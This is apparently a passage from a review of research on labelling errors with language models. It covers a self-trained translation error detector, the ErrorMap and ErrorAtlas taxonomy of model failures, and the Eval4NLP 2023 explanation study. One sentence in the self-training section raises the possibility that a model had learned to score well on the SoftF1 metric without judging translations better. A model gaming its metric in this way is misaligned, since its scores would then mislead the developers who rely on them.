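| Human marks | 0.826 | 0.571 | 0.915 |
| Own labels, two rounds | 0.864 | 0.573 | 0.933 |
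| Own labels, three rounds | 0.850 | 0.571 | 0.939 |

After two rounds, the self-trained model was better than the human-trained one at ranking systems and marking errors, and about equal at scoring single translations. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the SoftF1 results may favour their method, because they also used SoftF1 to choose the labels. The ranking result avoids this problem, but about two thirds of the self-trained model's lead in ranking comes from the original model getting worse when trained on human marks.

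In the third round, the ranking score fell under all three training methods that Lyu and colleagues tried, while SoftF1 stayed level or rose. They think the model's answers had become too similar for the comparison to add much information. The pattern would also fit a model that had become better at scoring well on SoftF1 but not at judging translations.

Comparing 256 answers can remove occasional mistakes, but not one that the model nearly always makes. If most of the answers don't mark *bekamen* as an error, the chosen label probably won't either, and the next version will learn that the verb is correct. Human annotators also make many mistakes, but they are less likely to all miss the same errors.

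The number of errors marked remained a problem. On the test set, annotators marked about 24,500 errors, the self-trained model 35,600 and the human-trained model 17,200. The self-trained model was close to the annotators in the share of errors it labelled as major, with 38 percent compared with their 37 percent. The original model labelled 50 percent as major.

Producing labels this way also takes a lot of compute. Training all the models in the study used 48 high-end GPUs almost continuously for ten weeks, and generating the answers to compare took about 70 percent of that time. The results also come from a single language model and one year's test data, so it remains unclear whether human annotation is unnecessary in general.

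### Labelling the failures of language models

Unchecked labels can also help developers analyse a model. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) uses an LLM to label why other language models give wrong answers. The LLM receives the question, the wrong answer and, where available, a reference answer and correct answers from other models. It lists what a correct answer needs, checks the wrong answer against that list and names the first major error. It then groups the labels into categories.

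Ashury-Tahan and colleagues applied the ErrorMap procedure to about 7,000 wrong answers by 83 models on 35 datasets to produce ErrorAtlas, a list of 17 kinds of error. Logical reasoning errors were the most common, followed by answers that left out something the question required.

These labels help diagnose why a model fails. On three benchmarks known for difficult reasoning, about 44 percent of the errors were more technical, such as miscalculations and missing elements. A developer who saw only the scores might have tried to improve the model's reasoning when many of the failures had another cause. In one comparison, Gemini 1.5 Pro made far fewer calculation errors than Gemini 1.5 Flash, so a user who needs calculations might decide that Pro is worth the higher price.

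The labels' accuracy is harder to establish, because another LLM did most of the checking. It accepted 91 percent of the individual analyses. It also chose the assigned category over a random alternative 92 percent of the time, but this is an easy test, since a random category is often obviously wrong.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues reworded the instructions and compared 100 pairs of labels by hand. In 25 pairs the labels described different errors, and in the other 75 they described much the same error at different levels of detail. The broad categories were more stable. With a larger sample and different wording, 88 percent of the original categories reappeared, though only 52 percent did with a smaller model and less data.

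Random labelling mistakes may matter little in a count of thousands of errors, but consistent ones can mislead a developer. Suppose a model makes 100 calculation errors and 100 reasoning errors, and the labeller always mistakes a fifth of the calculation errors for reasoning errors. The report will show 80 calculation errors and 120 reasoning errors. If a new version halves the calculation errors and changes nothing else, the report will show 40 and 110, and the developer will conclude that the model's reasoning has improved too.

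A label can also reflect a problem in the reference answer. When a user asked what the drug Tasmar contains, GPT-4o named its active ingredient, tolcapone, and described what the drug is for. The reference answer also listed every inactive ingredient, so ErrorMap recorded that the response omitted a required ingredient list. That label is reasonable if the user wanted the full list, but GPT-4o's answer was sufficient if they only wanted the active ingredient.

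Ashury-Tahan and colleagues acknowledge that a model's output shows only part of what happens inside it. Their method also needs answers that contain some reasoning, so it could be used on an LLM judge that writes out its reasons, but not on a metric that returns only a score, such as 0.8. Even with the judge, a label would describe a fault in the written reasons, which may not be how the judge reached its score.

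### Do written explanations help readers?

Few of the tests of written explanations described so far involved people, and the best-known human test in a metrics competition was very small. It was part of the 2023 Eval4NLP competition, in which teams prompted language models to score translations and summaries without training them further. Leiter, Opitz and colleagues (2023) report in *The Eval4NLP 2023 Shared Task on Prompting Large Language Models* that only two teams submitted explanations with their scores.

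Two members of the organising team compared the two systems' explanations for 50 summaries. They saw the source text, the summary, errors marked by humans and both systems' scores, and chose the explanation they preferred. One annotator chose the first system 27 times and the second 23 times. The other chose the first 24 times and the second 26 times. They made the same choice in 56 percent of cases, barely more than the 50 percent expected by chance.

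Many of the explanations were vague, with phrases such as "The summary has a good coherence and fluency". Some were correct. For example, one explanation was that a summary repeated the name of a man called Wimble without describing his life, but anyone who read the summary would have noticed this.

The annotators only said which of two explanations they preferred, so the result doesn't show that most of the explanations failed to help readers. To measure whether the explanations helped, the organisers would have needed a task, such as finding errors or predicting a score, and a control group that did the task without explanations. The 2025 user study of rules extracted from LLM judges included a prediction task but also lacked a control group.

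### Whether an error label is an explanation

Leiter and colleagues use a definition of explanation broad enough to include a mark on *bekamen* next to a score of 0.8, even if the mark shows nothing about how the metric works.

Many of the labels in these studies have a weaker connection to a metric. In the pre-filling study, the researchers kept GEMBA's marks but used human scores, so the marks didn't explain GEMBA's score to anyone. The uncertainty highlights in the post-editing study came from the translation model, with no metric involved. The self-trained detector's labels go straight into training without anyone reading them. Calling all of these labels explanations makes the term too broad to be useful. They are predictions about where a text is wrong, and they become explanations when someone uses them to understand a score.

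Leiter and colleagues claim that labelling needs plausible explanations and an accurate metric, but not faithfulness. The studies support the part about faithfulness. A translator can benefit from a correct highlight whatever its source, and faithfulness does not apply to the human-made highlights because they did not explain a model.

But plausibility isn't sufficient. Human-made highlights are about as plausible as highlights can be, since they reflect what several professionals would change, yet they did little to improve speed or overall quality. For draft marks, plausibility can even be a disadvantage, because an annotator who would delete an absurd mark at once may keep a believable mark on a correct word. When nobody checks the labels, how plausible an expert would find them matters only if it reflects how often they are right.
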